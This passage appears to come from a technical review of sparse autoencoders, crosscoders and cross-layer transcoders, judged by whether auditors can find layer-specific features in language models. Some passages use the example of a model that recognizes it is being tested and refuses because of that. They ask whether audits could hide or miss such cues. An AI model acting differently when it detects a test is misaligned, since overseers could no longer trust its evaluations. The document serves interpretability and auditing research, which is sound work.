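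| Test | Model | L0 | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | Pythia-1.4B | 40 | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Gemma-2-9B | 160 | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| Targeted perturbation, all layers together | Gemma-2-9B | 160 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| Targeted perturbation, each layer | Gemma-2-9B | 160 | 0.220 | 0.252 |
| Spurious correlation removal, all layers together | Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 0.035 | −0.022 |
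| Spurious correlation removal, each layer | Pythia-1.4B | 160 | −0.013 | −0.124 |

Ordinary SAEs were better than ReSAEs in most settings at removing a misleading cue without other damage. An auditor does something close to this when testing whether a suspicious latent drives a behavior. Poduval and colleagues take the result as a sign that deleting ReSAE latents at several layers can also remove useful signal.

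Two layers may share most of their variance while the small part that differs carries much of what matters for behavior, which is important for anyone trying to reduce the compute SAEs use. *ReSAE* and the math scores of Gromov and colleagues' pruned models both suggest this, but neither isolates the part that is new in the later layer. A direct test would be to rebuild a later layer from the affine map alone, with no SAE for the remainder, and measure how much worse the model gets and on which tasks. Poduval and colleagues report no such run. Their layers are also four to eight apart, so their remainder combines the work of several layers and would be smaller between immediate neighbors. Cross-entropy is also an average over ordinary text, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens barely affects it, whether a layer has just computed that feature or carried it forward from a much earlier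 one.

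## What is lost when one autoencoder serves several layers?

If neighboring layers share most of their variance, one SAE might cover several of them. Ghilardi and colleagues tried this on three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and called the method Group-SAE. It roughly halves the training compute and makes the usual quality measures slightly worse. An auditor also needs to know which features the separate SAEs capture and the shared one misses, and the published results are much less informative about that.

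### Grouping the layers

Ghilardi and colleagues choose the groups before they train any SAE:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of its training text and save the activations at every layer.
2. Compute the average angular distance between every pair of layers, with the measure that Gromov and colleagues used for pruning.
3. Start with each layer as its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between a layer in one and a layer in the other.
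4. For each possible number of groups, take the largest distance inside each group and average over the groups. Keep the smallest number of groups for which this average is below 0.2.

The average in step 4 is the average maximum angular distance, or AMAD:

$$\text{AMAD}(G) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g$$

where $D_g$ is the angular distance between the two least similar layers in group $g$. With one SAE per layer, it is zero. Ghilardi and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 because reconstruction error began to rise faster around there. They saw this in the same three models on which they then evaluated the method, so the threshold may suit other models less well.

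An angular distance of 0.2 is 36 degrees, which is not very close. The chosen groupings have an AMAD of 0.18 to 0.19, or 32 to 34 degrees. At that angle, about 30% of one activation's squared length is perpendicular to the other. Even the two most similar layers in Pythia-1B are about 25 degrees apart. When its 15 layers are split into 14 groups, only one group has two layers, so the AMAD of 0.010 implies a distance of about 14 × 0.010 = 0.14 between them. The groups are small as a result, with one or two layers each in Pythia-160M and two to four in the larger models.

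Ghilardi and colleagues then train one TopK SAE per group, with $K = 128$ and an expansion factor of 16. For each of a billion training tokens, they take the activation from one randomly chosen layer in the group. A shared SAE trains on as many activations as an ordinary one, but in a four-layer group only about 250 million come from any one layer. This reduction matters most for features that rarely fire. The training loss is FVU, because raw squared error would give more weight to layers with larger activations.

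A shared SAE can handle layers that differ, since it can use different latents at each one. But the layers have to share a fixed number of latents. The four layers of the largest group in Pythia-1B share 32,768 latents, compared with a total of 131,072 if each had its own SAE. Many of the 98,304 lost latents would have been duplicates, because separate SAEs each learn their own copy of a feature that persists from layer to layer, but sharing is harmless only if nearly all of them would have been.

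### Savings and average losses

With $A$ for the cost of running the model and $T$ for the cost of training one SAE, as before, the fraction of compute saved is

$$\Delta(G) = 1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT}$$

This table gives the results for both and for a third option, a narrower SAE on every layer, which uses as much compute as grouping. Values marked with a tilde come from subtracting the approximate differences that Ghilardi and colleagues report.

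| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Groups | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Compute saved | 42.5% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| FVU, separate SAEs | ~0.093 | ~0.123 | ~0.167 |
| FVU, grouped SAEs | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.182 |
| FVU, narrower separate SAEs | 0.115 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| Cross-entropy increase, separate SAEs | ~5.4% | ~5.3% | ~5.8% |
| Cross-entropy increase, grouped SAEs | 6.01% | 5.94% | 6.43% |
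| Cross-entropy increase, narrower separate SAEs | 7.37% | 7.10% | 8.10% |

The savings look slightly too high. Ghilardi and colleagues leave the last layer out of every group because its activations are already in the form the model converts into next-token predictions, and its reconstruction errors follow a different pattern. That layer therefore needs its own SAE, which they appear to include in the total for full coverage but not in the total for grouping. Including it in both lowers the savings to about 35%, 50% and 48%.

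Sharing one SAE across several layers raises the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 0.015 in all three models, which is 16%, 12% and 9% more than with separate SAEs. It also makes the increase in cross-entropy about 0.62 percentage points larger, so the damage to the model's predictions grows by about 11%.

These losses are small on average, but averaging over all the grouped layers can hide a larger loss in one group. If the whole loss in Pythia-1B fell on the four-layer group, that group's FVU would be worse by 0.056. FVU also gives most weight to high-variance directions, and sometimes a single direction dominates it.

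In every model, grouping gave a 3–6% lower FVU and a 16–21% smaller increase in cross-entropy than narrowing. The two options have the same total number of latents across the model, but in Pythia-1B, 32,768 of them are available to each layer with grouping and only 12,288 with narrower SAEs. These results are good evidence for grouping over narrowing if an auditor has to choose between them.

The exact choice of groups seems to matter less. Dividing the layers into groups of nearly equal size gave a higher FVU in every model. But in Pythia-160M it gave a smaller cross-entropy increase, 5.40%, which is about the same as with separate SAEs, even though it left over a fifth more variance unexplained than they did. As with ReSAEs, which dictionary is better depends on the measure used.

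Ghilardi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one expansion factor, one sparsity rule and one family of models, and that they evaluated the SAEs on text from the same collection they used for training. They leave Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to later work.

### One dictionary for the whole model

Ghilardi and colleagues also trained a single SAE on all layers but the last. By the formula above, this saves about 80% of the compute for Pythia-1B, but the single SAE gave the worst reconstruction and the worst predictions of any grouping. For this grouping, AMAD is 0.45 to 0.48, so the activations of the least similar layers are nearly perpendicular.

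*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a paper on whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, goes further. A footnote there states that one SAE for all layers cannot converge to a coherent result, because the residual stream changes too much with depth. That is too strong. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained exactly such dictionaries on models with 70 million to about 3 billion parameters. In the three Pythia models where they also trained separate SAEs with the same settings, the multi-layer SAE was about as good at each layer as the SAE made for that layer. (They left the last layer out of this comparison, for much the same reason as Ghilardi and colleagues.)

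They probably had more success because their dictionaries had an expansion factor of 64 and because they trained on each token's activations from all layers, instead of from one layer chosen at random. Training therefore took about as much compute as training a separate SAE of the same width for every layer. One dictionary can apparently serve a whole small model if its makers give up the saving in training compute, and it still has far fewer latents to store and label than separate SAEs would.

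Sharing one autoencoder across several layers didn't work equally well for every model. For Gemma-2-2B, replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised the cross-entropy by 1.48, even after 2.5 times as much training. An increase of that size typically cuts the probability of the correct token by more than three quarters.

### Where shared latents fire

Lawson and colleagues wanted to follow features through the residual stream. They found that a latent usually fired at a single layer on any given token, and that the layer varied from token to token. They had expected a latent to switch on at one layer and stay on.

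To measure this, they took the share of latent $j$'s activation on token $t$ that falls at layer $\ell$:

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(\mathbf{x}_t^{(\ell)})}{\sum_{\ell'} f_j(\mathbf{x}_t^{(\ell')})}$$

If a latent fires at only one layer, the variance of the layer number under this distribution is zero. A latent that fires only at layer 5 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half has a variance of zero on each token, but 4 when pooled over tokens. Real latents showed a similar pattern. Pooled over 10 million tokens, the variance for an average latent was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together, but on a single token it was only about 1–10% of the latent's own pooled variance.

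This complicates one of Ghilardi and colleagues' arguments. They found that a latent in their grouped SAEs typically fires most at one layer and less at neighboring layers. Latents that fire mostly at the first or last layer of a group were the most specific to that layer. Ghilardi and colleagues take the spread across layers as support for sharing an SAE. But they pooled a million tokens, so a latent that seems to cover three layers may fire at each of them on different tokens.

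There are at least three possible reasons for the single-layer pattern. The model may represent the feature at only one layer. It may rotate the feature, so that a different latent picks it up at the next layer. Or the feature may keep its direction, but TopK with $K = 32$ sets its latent to zero because at least 32 others have larger activations.

Lawson and colleagues tested for rotation with the tuned lens, a set of affine maps that other researchers had trained to translate each layer's activations into the form used at the last layer. They applied the maps before encoding and reversed them after decoding. If rotation were the main cause, latents should have become active at many more layers. On single tokens, latents did spread across somewhat more layers, but the pooled ratio fell to about 40%, and most latents still fired at few layers. The test is imperfect because the maps were trained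 only to match the model's final next-token predictions, so they may not align features that have little effect on the next token.

The dictionary did not store a near-identical copy of each latent for every layer, since few pairs of latents had a high decoder cosine. However, this check would not detect rotated copies.

Sharing seems to increase with model size. In larger Pythia models, adjacent layers were more similar and the pooled ratio was higher, and Ghilardi and colleagues also saw more spreading in their larger models. However, when Lawson and colleagues counted the layers at which a latent fired on at least 0.1% of tokens, the share of layers did not rise with model size. The trend is encouraging for sharing dictionaries in large models, but extrapolating it to a frontier model would be rash.

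### Choosing one layer per token

Another way to share a dictionary is to pick one layer for each token and encode only that layer's activation. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small router to choose among nine layers of Llama-3.2-1B. The router uses the sum of the nine activations to compute a weight for each layer, then passes on the activation from the layer with the highest weight. The dictionary does not receive the other eight layers' activations for that token.

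The two published accounts of this method conflict. Shi and colleagues found 22.5% more interpretable features than with ordinary SAEs, and weights that were high for both shallow and deep layers. *ScopeSAE* trained the same design, but the router chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which rewards the router for picking whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct. Its version also had slightly fewer interpretable latents than an ordinary TopK SAE (2,784 against 2,916).

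Both descriptions of the router could be correct. Shi and colleagues plotted the weights, while the *ScopeSAE* figure counts how often each layer has the largest weight, and a layer can have the largest weight nearly every time while being only slightly ahead. Shi and colleagues also warn that the weights depend on the dictionary's width and sparsity. Either way, an auditor could believe that such a dictionary covers nine layers when it covers one. The auditor would not detect this from the interpretability score. In the *ScopeSAE* comparison, the latents of the collapsed version scored 4.25 out of 5, against 4.15 for the ordinary SAE.

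*ScopeSAE* uses gradients to pick the layer whose activation matters most for predicting the next token, and its choices spread over all nine layers. This fixes the collapse but favors layers that affect the next token over layers that matter only later. For example, a model might form a plan at one token and act on it a hundred tokens later, and *ScopeSAE* could miss the layer that holds the plan.

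### Good latents and missing features

Ghilardi and colleagues conclude that grouped SAEs are about as interpretable as separate ones. They sampled 64 latents per SAE and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label them and test the labels, both on whole passages and on highlighted tokens. The grouped SAEs scored close to the separate ones as long as AMAD stayed below about 0.2.

This supports the claim that the latents that exist typically make about as much sense as before. Even for that claim, 64 is a small sample. If 1% of an SAE's latents were nonsense, a sample of 64 would miss all of them about half the time, since $0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$.

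Scoring a sample of latents for interpretability cannot show which features are missing, however large the sample. If someone deleted half the latents in a good JumpReLU SAE at random, each remaining latent would still fire on the same text and get the same score, so the average interpretability would not change, apart from sampling noise. A count of interpretable latents would fall, but it would not show whether the deleted latents were duplicates or the only ones that represented something an auditor needed.

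To measure coverage, one needs a list of features that does not come from the dictionary under test. Ghilardi and colleagues have one measurement of this type. For each latent $k$ of a separate SAE, they find the most similar decoder direction in the shared SAE, and then average over all $M$ latents:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \max_{l}\; \mathbf{d}_k^{\text{separate}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_l^{\text{shared}}$$

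For each layer, mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) was highest for the shared SAE whose group contained that layer.

The average cosine barely changes when a small share of latents is lost. Suppose that most latents for one layer of Pythia-1B have a match with a cosine of 0.8, but 1% of them, or 328 latents, have no counterpart. The best of 32,768 random directions would still have a cosine of about 0.1 with each of those, so the average would fall only from 0.800 to 0.793.

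It would be more useful to count the latents in the separate SAEs that have no close match in the shared one, and to check whether the apparent matches fire on the same tokens. This count would need a baseline from a second set of separate SAEs with different random starting weights, because Paulo and Belrose found that many latents fail to match even then. Ghilardi and colleagues released all their SAEs, so only the second set would need to be trained.

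### What the layer tells an auditor

With Group-SAE or a multi-layer SAE, an auditor can still encode each layer's activation separately and record where a latent fires. But the latent has only one label for all the layers it serves, and that label may not fit each of them. If a shared SAE merged GPT-2's general "evidence" latent at layer 2 with the courtroom one at layer 4, the labeling model would receive a mixture of passages with nothing to show which layer each came from. It would probably label the latent "evidence", and an auditor would miss that GPT-2 had narrowed the meaning to the legal sense by layer 4.

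Sharing one autoencoder across layers also makes it harder to establish the order of events. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model refused a request because it recognized a test. The auditor would want to know at which layer "this is a test" first appears, which cues it comes from, and whether it appears before the refusal. If a shared latent for tests fires at layer 6 but not at layer 7, the model may have overwritten the feature, rotated it, or kept it while other latents outscored it. Lawson and colleagues' results suggest that such gaps are common. Separate SAEs have gaps too, but an auditor can at least compare their dictionaries to see whether layer 7 has its own latent for tests.

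When a method chooses the layer for each token, a latent may tend to activate at one layer, but it is not guaranteed to. *ScopeSAE* acknowledges that its training does not enforce this. In its sample of 100 latents, 95 drew at least 80% of their activations from one layer. For the other five, an auditor could not name a single layer where the computation happens, or choose one in which to remove the latent and test whether the behavior changes.

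Labeling each shared latent separately at every layer it serves would expose changes in its meaning. But a four-layer group would then need up to four labels per latent, which would cancel the reduction in labeling work that the shared dictionary was meant to provide.

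## Do crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders keep layer-specific features?

An SAE shared across several layers has to give each latent the same direction at all of them. A crosscoder gives each latent a separate decoder direction for every layer, so one latent can represent a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design at Anthropic, and Google's Gemma Scope 2 also includes some crosscoders. A crosscoder could mislead an auditor if a feature present at only one layer ends up in a latent that seems to belong to all of them. How likely this is depends largely on how heavily training penalizes a latent for writing to an extra layer.

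### How a crosscoder works

For each token, the encoder adds up contributions from all $L$ layers:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)}\,\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

This gives one list of latent activations for the whole model. Each layer then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's activation from the common list:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(\ell)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}$$

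Write $\mathbf{d}_i^{(\ell)}$ for the direction that latent $i$ adds at layer $\ell$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \mathbf{x}^{(\ell)} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(\ell)} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{(\ell)} \rVert_2$$

The length of $\mathbf{d}_i^{(\ell)}$, called the decoder norm, measures how strongly the latent writes to layer $\ell$. A layer-specific feature should show up as a latent with a large norm at one layer and a norm near zero at the others.

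A crosscoder with $M$ latents has an encoder and a decoder of size $n \times M$ for each of $L$ layers, which is exactly as many parameters as $L$ separate SAEs of the same width. For Llama-3.1-8B at an expansion factor of 32, a crosscoder still has 34 billion parameters, but 131,072 latents to label instead of 4.2 million. It therefore saves work in labeling and in tracing circuits, since a feature that persists through ten layers appears once instead of ten times. On an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoders reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss. They also tried restricting each latent to a window of neighboring layers, which reduced the compute but worsened the loss roughly in proportion.

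In a random sample of 50 latents, most decoder norms peaked at one layer and fell off on either side, sometimes abruptly, though many stayed substantial across most of the model. Decoder directions changed considerably across layers, even where the norm stayed high, which is a good reason to use a separate decoder for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues also had the impression that latents peaking at a given layer resembled those of an SAE trained on that layer. These results suggested that crosscoders keep layer-specific features, though they presented the work as preliminary.

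Crosscoders lose some layer-specific information however they are trained, because each latent has a single activation per token for all layers together. If a model overwrites its representation of "this is a test" at layer 7 on one prompt and keeps it until layer 20 on another, the latent can fire identically on both. The decoder norms can't distinguish the two cases, because they are the same for every token. Using shared SAEs that encode each layer separately, Lawson and colleagues found that the layer at which a latent fires does vary from token to token.

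### Functional coherence

Decoder norms show where a latent writes, but not which layers make it fire. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured both. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. For sparsity, they used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, here 64, but lets the number vary between tokens.

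Their first measure, norm coherence, is the sum of a latent's decoder norms across layers divided by the largest of those norms. It ranges from 1, when the latent writes to only one layer, to $L$, when it writes equally to all $L$ layers.

**Functional coherence** does the same for the input. Set one layer's activation to zero, leave the others alone, and see how much the latent's activation changes relative to its original value:

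$$S_i^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{f_i(\mathbf{x}) - f_i(\mathbf{x}\text{ with layer }\ell\text{ zeroed})}{f_i(\mathbf{x})}\right|, \qquad c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^{(\ell)}}{\max_\ell S_i^{(\ell)}}$$

A latent might read four layers that contribute 0.2, 3.0, 0.5 and 0.3 to its activation, for a total of 4.0. Zeroing the layers one at a time changes the activation by 5%, 75%, 12.5% and 7.5%. These add up to 100%, so the functional coherence is $1/0.75 \approx 1.3$. If the same latent has decoder norms of 0.9, 1.0, 0.95 and 0.85, its norm coherence is 3.7. Someone reading the norms would conclude that the latent spans all four layers, even though a single layer largely determines whether it fires.

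On Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoders' norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of a possible 8, but their functional coherence averaged only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that each latent depends on about two layers and that crosscoders largely fail to learn cross-layer features.

The measurement is convincing, but a coherence of 2 doesn't necessarily mean that a latent reads from only two layers. A latent that changes by 70% for one layer and by 10% for each of the other seven also has a coherence of 2. Even if a latent reads from one layer, the feature may exist in others. If a feature persists through all eight layers, any one of them contains enough information to detect it, so the encoder doesn't need to read the rest. Zero is also an unusual value for an activation, so layers whose activations have larger norms may look more important than they are. The measurement does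 show that when a latent's decoder norms are similar across layers, an auditor cannot tell from them which layer made it fire.

### Does masking erase single-layer features?

Demou and colleagues changed two things. A standard crosscoder stores an independent weight for each combination of activation coordinate $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$. The fmxcoder builds these weights from shared parts. In the simpler of the two versions they tested,

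$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\,U_{ir}\,V_{\ell r}$$

where the columns of $V$ are patterns across layers that all latents draw on, and $U$ holds each latent's own mixture of them. The main results come from a more flexible factorization, the tensor ring, based on the same idea. The other change is masking. During training, the input from each layer has a 5% chance of being zero, while the loss still requires the crosscoder to rebuild every layer. A latent that reads several layers can survive the loss of one.

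Factorization alone left functional coherence near 2, but adding masking roughly doubled it. Demou and colleagues also ran sparse probing on six text classification tasks, using the best single latent for each class. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses (higher is better).

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, 5% masking |
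|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

On three of the four models, the standard crosscoder did much worse than separate SAEs. The fmxcoders did better than both, and their squared reconstruction error was 25–50% lower than the crosscoder's. A language model judge found 1,195 to 3,319 latents with a clear meaning in each masked fmxcoder, compared with 128 to 405 in the standard crosscoders. These results come from single training runs, and Demou and colleagues acknowledge that the judge, a small model called GPT-4o-mini, is not always reliable at separating meaning from grammar.

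These fmxcoders have as many parameters as the crosscoders they replace. A smaller experiment on Pythia-410M looks more promising for anyone with a tight budget, because with one eighth of the parameters, the simpler factorization had a squared error of about 0.045, slightly below the standard crosscoder's 0.05.

Masking is meant to make single-layer latents less useful, so it might remove features that really do exist at only one layer. Suppose a feature adds a vector of squared length $a^2$ at one layer and nothing elsewhere. Without a latent for it, the crosscoder's error includes $a^2$ every time the feature appears. With a latent, that error returns only when the layer is masked, which happens with probability $p$, so the latent reduces the error by $(1-p)\,a^2$ on average. At $p = 0.05$, this is 95% of the reduction without masking. The loss is small, but latents compete for 64 places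 per token, and a single-layer latent that would otherwise only just be selected could be displaced by one that reads several layers.

Masked fmxcoders still contain single-layer latents. Demou and colleagues' examples of these detect digits, closing brackets and fragments of words, while their high-coherence examples include words of regret and US states. These examples may understate how useful single-layer latents are, because masking lowered the F1 score by 5 to 9 points on every model, and by up to 14 in a wider sweep of settings. Demou and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty on localized features, which implies that some of the latents that masking suppresses were good at picking out a topic or a language.

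Auditors are most likely to miss features that the model computes, uses and overwrites within a layer or two. Counting unmatched latents, as suggested for Group-SAE, would test this if the count were restricted to single-layer latents and run with and without masking. Demou and colleagues don't report this count.

### Why some crosscoders have no layer-exclusive latents

In an appendix to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trained small crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. They called a latent exclusive to one layer if that layer had more than 90% of its total decoder norm. The number of exclusive latents depended on the sparsity rule. TopK produced none, and neither did a penalty on the norm of the two decoder vectors joined end to end, $\sqrt{\lVert\mathbf{d}^{(12)}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{d}^{(16)}\rVert^2}$. A penalty on the sum of the separate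 norms, $\lVert\mathbf{d}^{(12)}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}^{(16)}\rVert$, did produce them.

Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose layer 12 has a feature for exam vocabulary, layer 16 has one for "this conversation is a test", and the two usually fire together. The crosscoder can give each feature its own latent or combine them in one latent that writes both directions. If every norm and activation equals 1, the sparsity penalties are as follows.

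| Sparsity rule | One combined latent | Two exclusive latents | Exclusive latents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate norms | 2 | 2 | 1–28% |
| Norm of the joined vectors | 1.41 | 2 | none |
| TopK | 1 place | 2 places | none |

The last two rules favor combining the two features. The model's recognition that it is being tested would then share a latent with the other feature. Reconstruction is worse only on tokens where one feature appears without the other, which may be the tokens an auditor cares about.

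The sum-of-norms result depends strongly on sparsity. With a weak sparsity penalty and about 2,700 active latents per token, 7% of latents were exclusive to layer 12 and 21% to layer 16. With about 63 active latents, a more usual number, the shares were 0.02% and 1.07% (roughly 2 and 88 of the 8,192 latents). Layer 16 may have more exclusive latents because the residual stream keeps most of what layer 12 contained and later layers add to it. As a check, Delisle and Tan gave the crosscoder two copies of the same layer, and none of the rules produced exclusive latents.

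The experiment is small, with about three million training tokens and one random seed for these counts, but it shows that the loss can make latents appear shared. Finding no latents exclusive to layer 16 in a TopK crosscoder is therefore not evidence that the model computed nothing new between layers 12 and 16. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum of norms in 2024 partly for this reason, and recommended the joined version only where finding layer-specific features did not matter. Demou and colleagues' BatchTopK rule does not penalize separate norms, which may help explain why their decoder norms were so even.

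### False exclusives when comparing two models

The sum of norms can also err in the other direction. The evidence comes from crosscoders that read the same layer of two models instead of two layers of one model, which auditors use to find what finetuning added. A latent with a decoder norm near zero in the original model should be new in the finetuned one. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents out of a million, and most of these were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents tend to fire often and on unrelated things.

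Many features that appear exclusive to the chat-tuned model may not be. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the sum-of-norms penalty can hide a concept's presence in the base model.

In **complete shrinkage**, the concept is present in the base model but weak. If its true strength there is $c$ and the latent writes it with strength $s$, the base model's share of the loss is $(c-s)^2 + \lambda s$. This is smallest at $s = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. Any concept weaker than $\lambda/2$ in the base model therefore gets a base decoder norm of exactly zero, and its contribution stays in the reconstruction error.

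In **latent decoupling**, one latent represents the concept in the chat model and other latents represent it in the base model. The sum-of-norms penalty is the same for this as for one shared latent (2 in both cases in the table above), so it doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Their test, latent scaling, takes a chat-only latent and asks how well it would explain the base model's activations if training had allowed it to. They find the multiplier $\beta$ that minimizes

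$$\sum_{t} \lVert \beta\, f_j(\mathbf{x}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{y}_t \rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathbf{y}_t$ is either the base model's reconstruction error on token $t$, which exposes shrinkage, or its reconstruction, which exposes decoupling. They then divide $\beta$ by the value for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the concept really is missing from the base model.

On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a crosscoder with the sum-of-norms penalty produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. With BatchTopK, most chat-only latents passed, including latents for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal, so TopK-style rules do not always eliminate exclusive latents. Minder and colleagues' version ranks latents by activation multiplied by the sum of the two norms, and they trained on far more text than Delisle and Tan. Either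 difference might explain why the two groups' results differ.

Latent scaling would be a useful check on crosscoders that span layers, but it needs changing first. It tests whether a concept is present in the base model along the chat model's direction, which works because finetuning barely changes most directions. Directions change more between layers, so the test would wrongly label a feature that had only rotated as exclusive to one layer.

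### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so it models a computation instead of a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $\mathbf{y}^{(\ell)}$ for the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$,

$$\mathbf{f}^{(\ell)} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)}\,\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to \ell)}\,\mathbf{f}^{(k)}$$

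In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use these latents as the nodes of Anthropic's attribution graphs. When they replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

A cross-layer transcoder needs many parameters because each layer has a separate decoder for itself and every later layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 latents per layer. That takes 666 decoders and, by the arithmetic used for SAEs, about 94 billion parameters in total, compared with about 10 billion for a separate transcoder at each layer. As with crosscoders, the user gets a simpler graph.

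Each latent reads from a definite layer, but that layer may be too early. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original model's, and they test its graphs by perturbing latents and comparing the effects. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example with an ordinary transcoder and a network that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a latent that detected that input and produced the whole answer, although the network had memorized nothing.

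Olah argued that an ordinary transcoder's computation can diverge only so far from the model's, because it has to reproduce the model's state after every step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory matches after each operation are probably the same program. The argument is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, which also has to match every MLP output but can produce a late output directly from early latents, without using the steps between.

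### Skipped steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows this happening in a hand-wired network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, two for each XOR. One computes ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 if a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 only if the inputs differ in both pairs.

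A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer latents when the sparsity pressure was high enough. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained on the same data, recovered the second step. In the cross-layer circuit, the inputs appear to cause the answer directly, so an auditor would not learn that the network combines two earlier results.

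The sparsity penalty for cross-layer transcoders favors merging latents, as it does in crosscoders. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty uses the norm of each latent's concatenated decoder vectors, so a latent that writes with equal strength to nine layers incurs about the same penalty as three that write to one layer each. Once an early latent is active, extending it to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating new latents there.

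On real models, the evidence from Lange and colleagues is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer, trained in a matching setup, had similar numbers throughout. They also studied how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software license, which contains a list of verbs ending in "sell". The separate transcoders had late-layer latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these latents changed "sell" to "selling", even in a license the researchers had made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no such latents, and its graph suggested that the model had only memorized the license.

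This is close to a demonstrated blind spot, because the missing latents respond to a general pattern and change the output. But different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so width or training data might explain part of the difference. Lange and colleagues also concede that they cannot rule out that the model uses a lookup table here, because they do not know the true circuit.

One reader objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it predicts the wrong behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and proposed testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. Lange liked the test but answered that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, as two methods of multiplication do. Lange's stricter standard seems right for audits, because a shortcut could predict every refusal correctly and still hide whether the model had first recognized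 a test. Another objection was that the license example was just one missed feature. Lange replied that the loss encourages such misses and that more case studies were under way.

The problem appears milder in Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen3-8B. It has a budget of 360 active latents per token across the whole model, and their distribution among layers is learned in training. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received the most, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16, so the computation did not collapse into the first layer or two. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its difficulty would justify, and the last layer received only 0.9. Compared with a fixed 10 latents per layer, reconstruction improved at 27 layers and got worse at the last nine. Features specific to those late layers are therefore the most likely to lack a latent.

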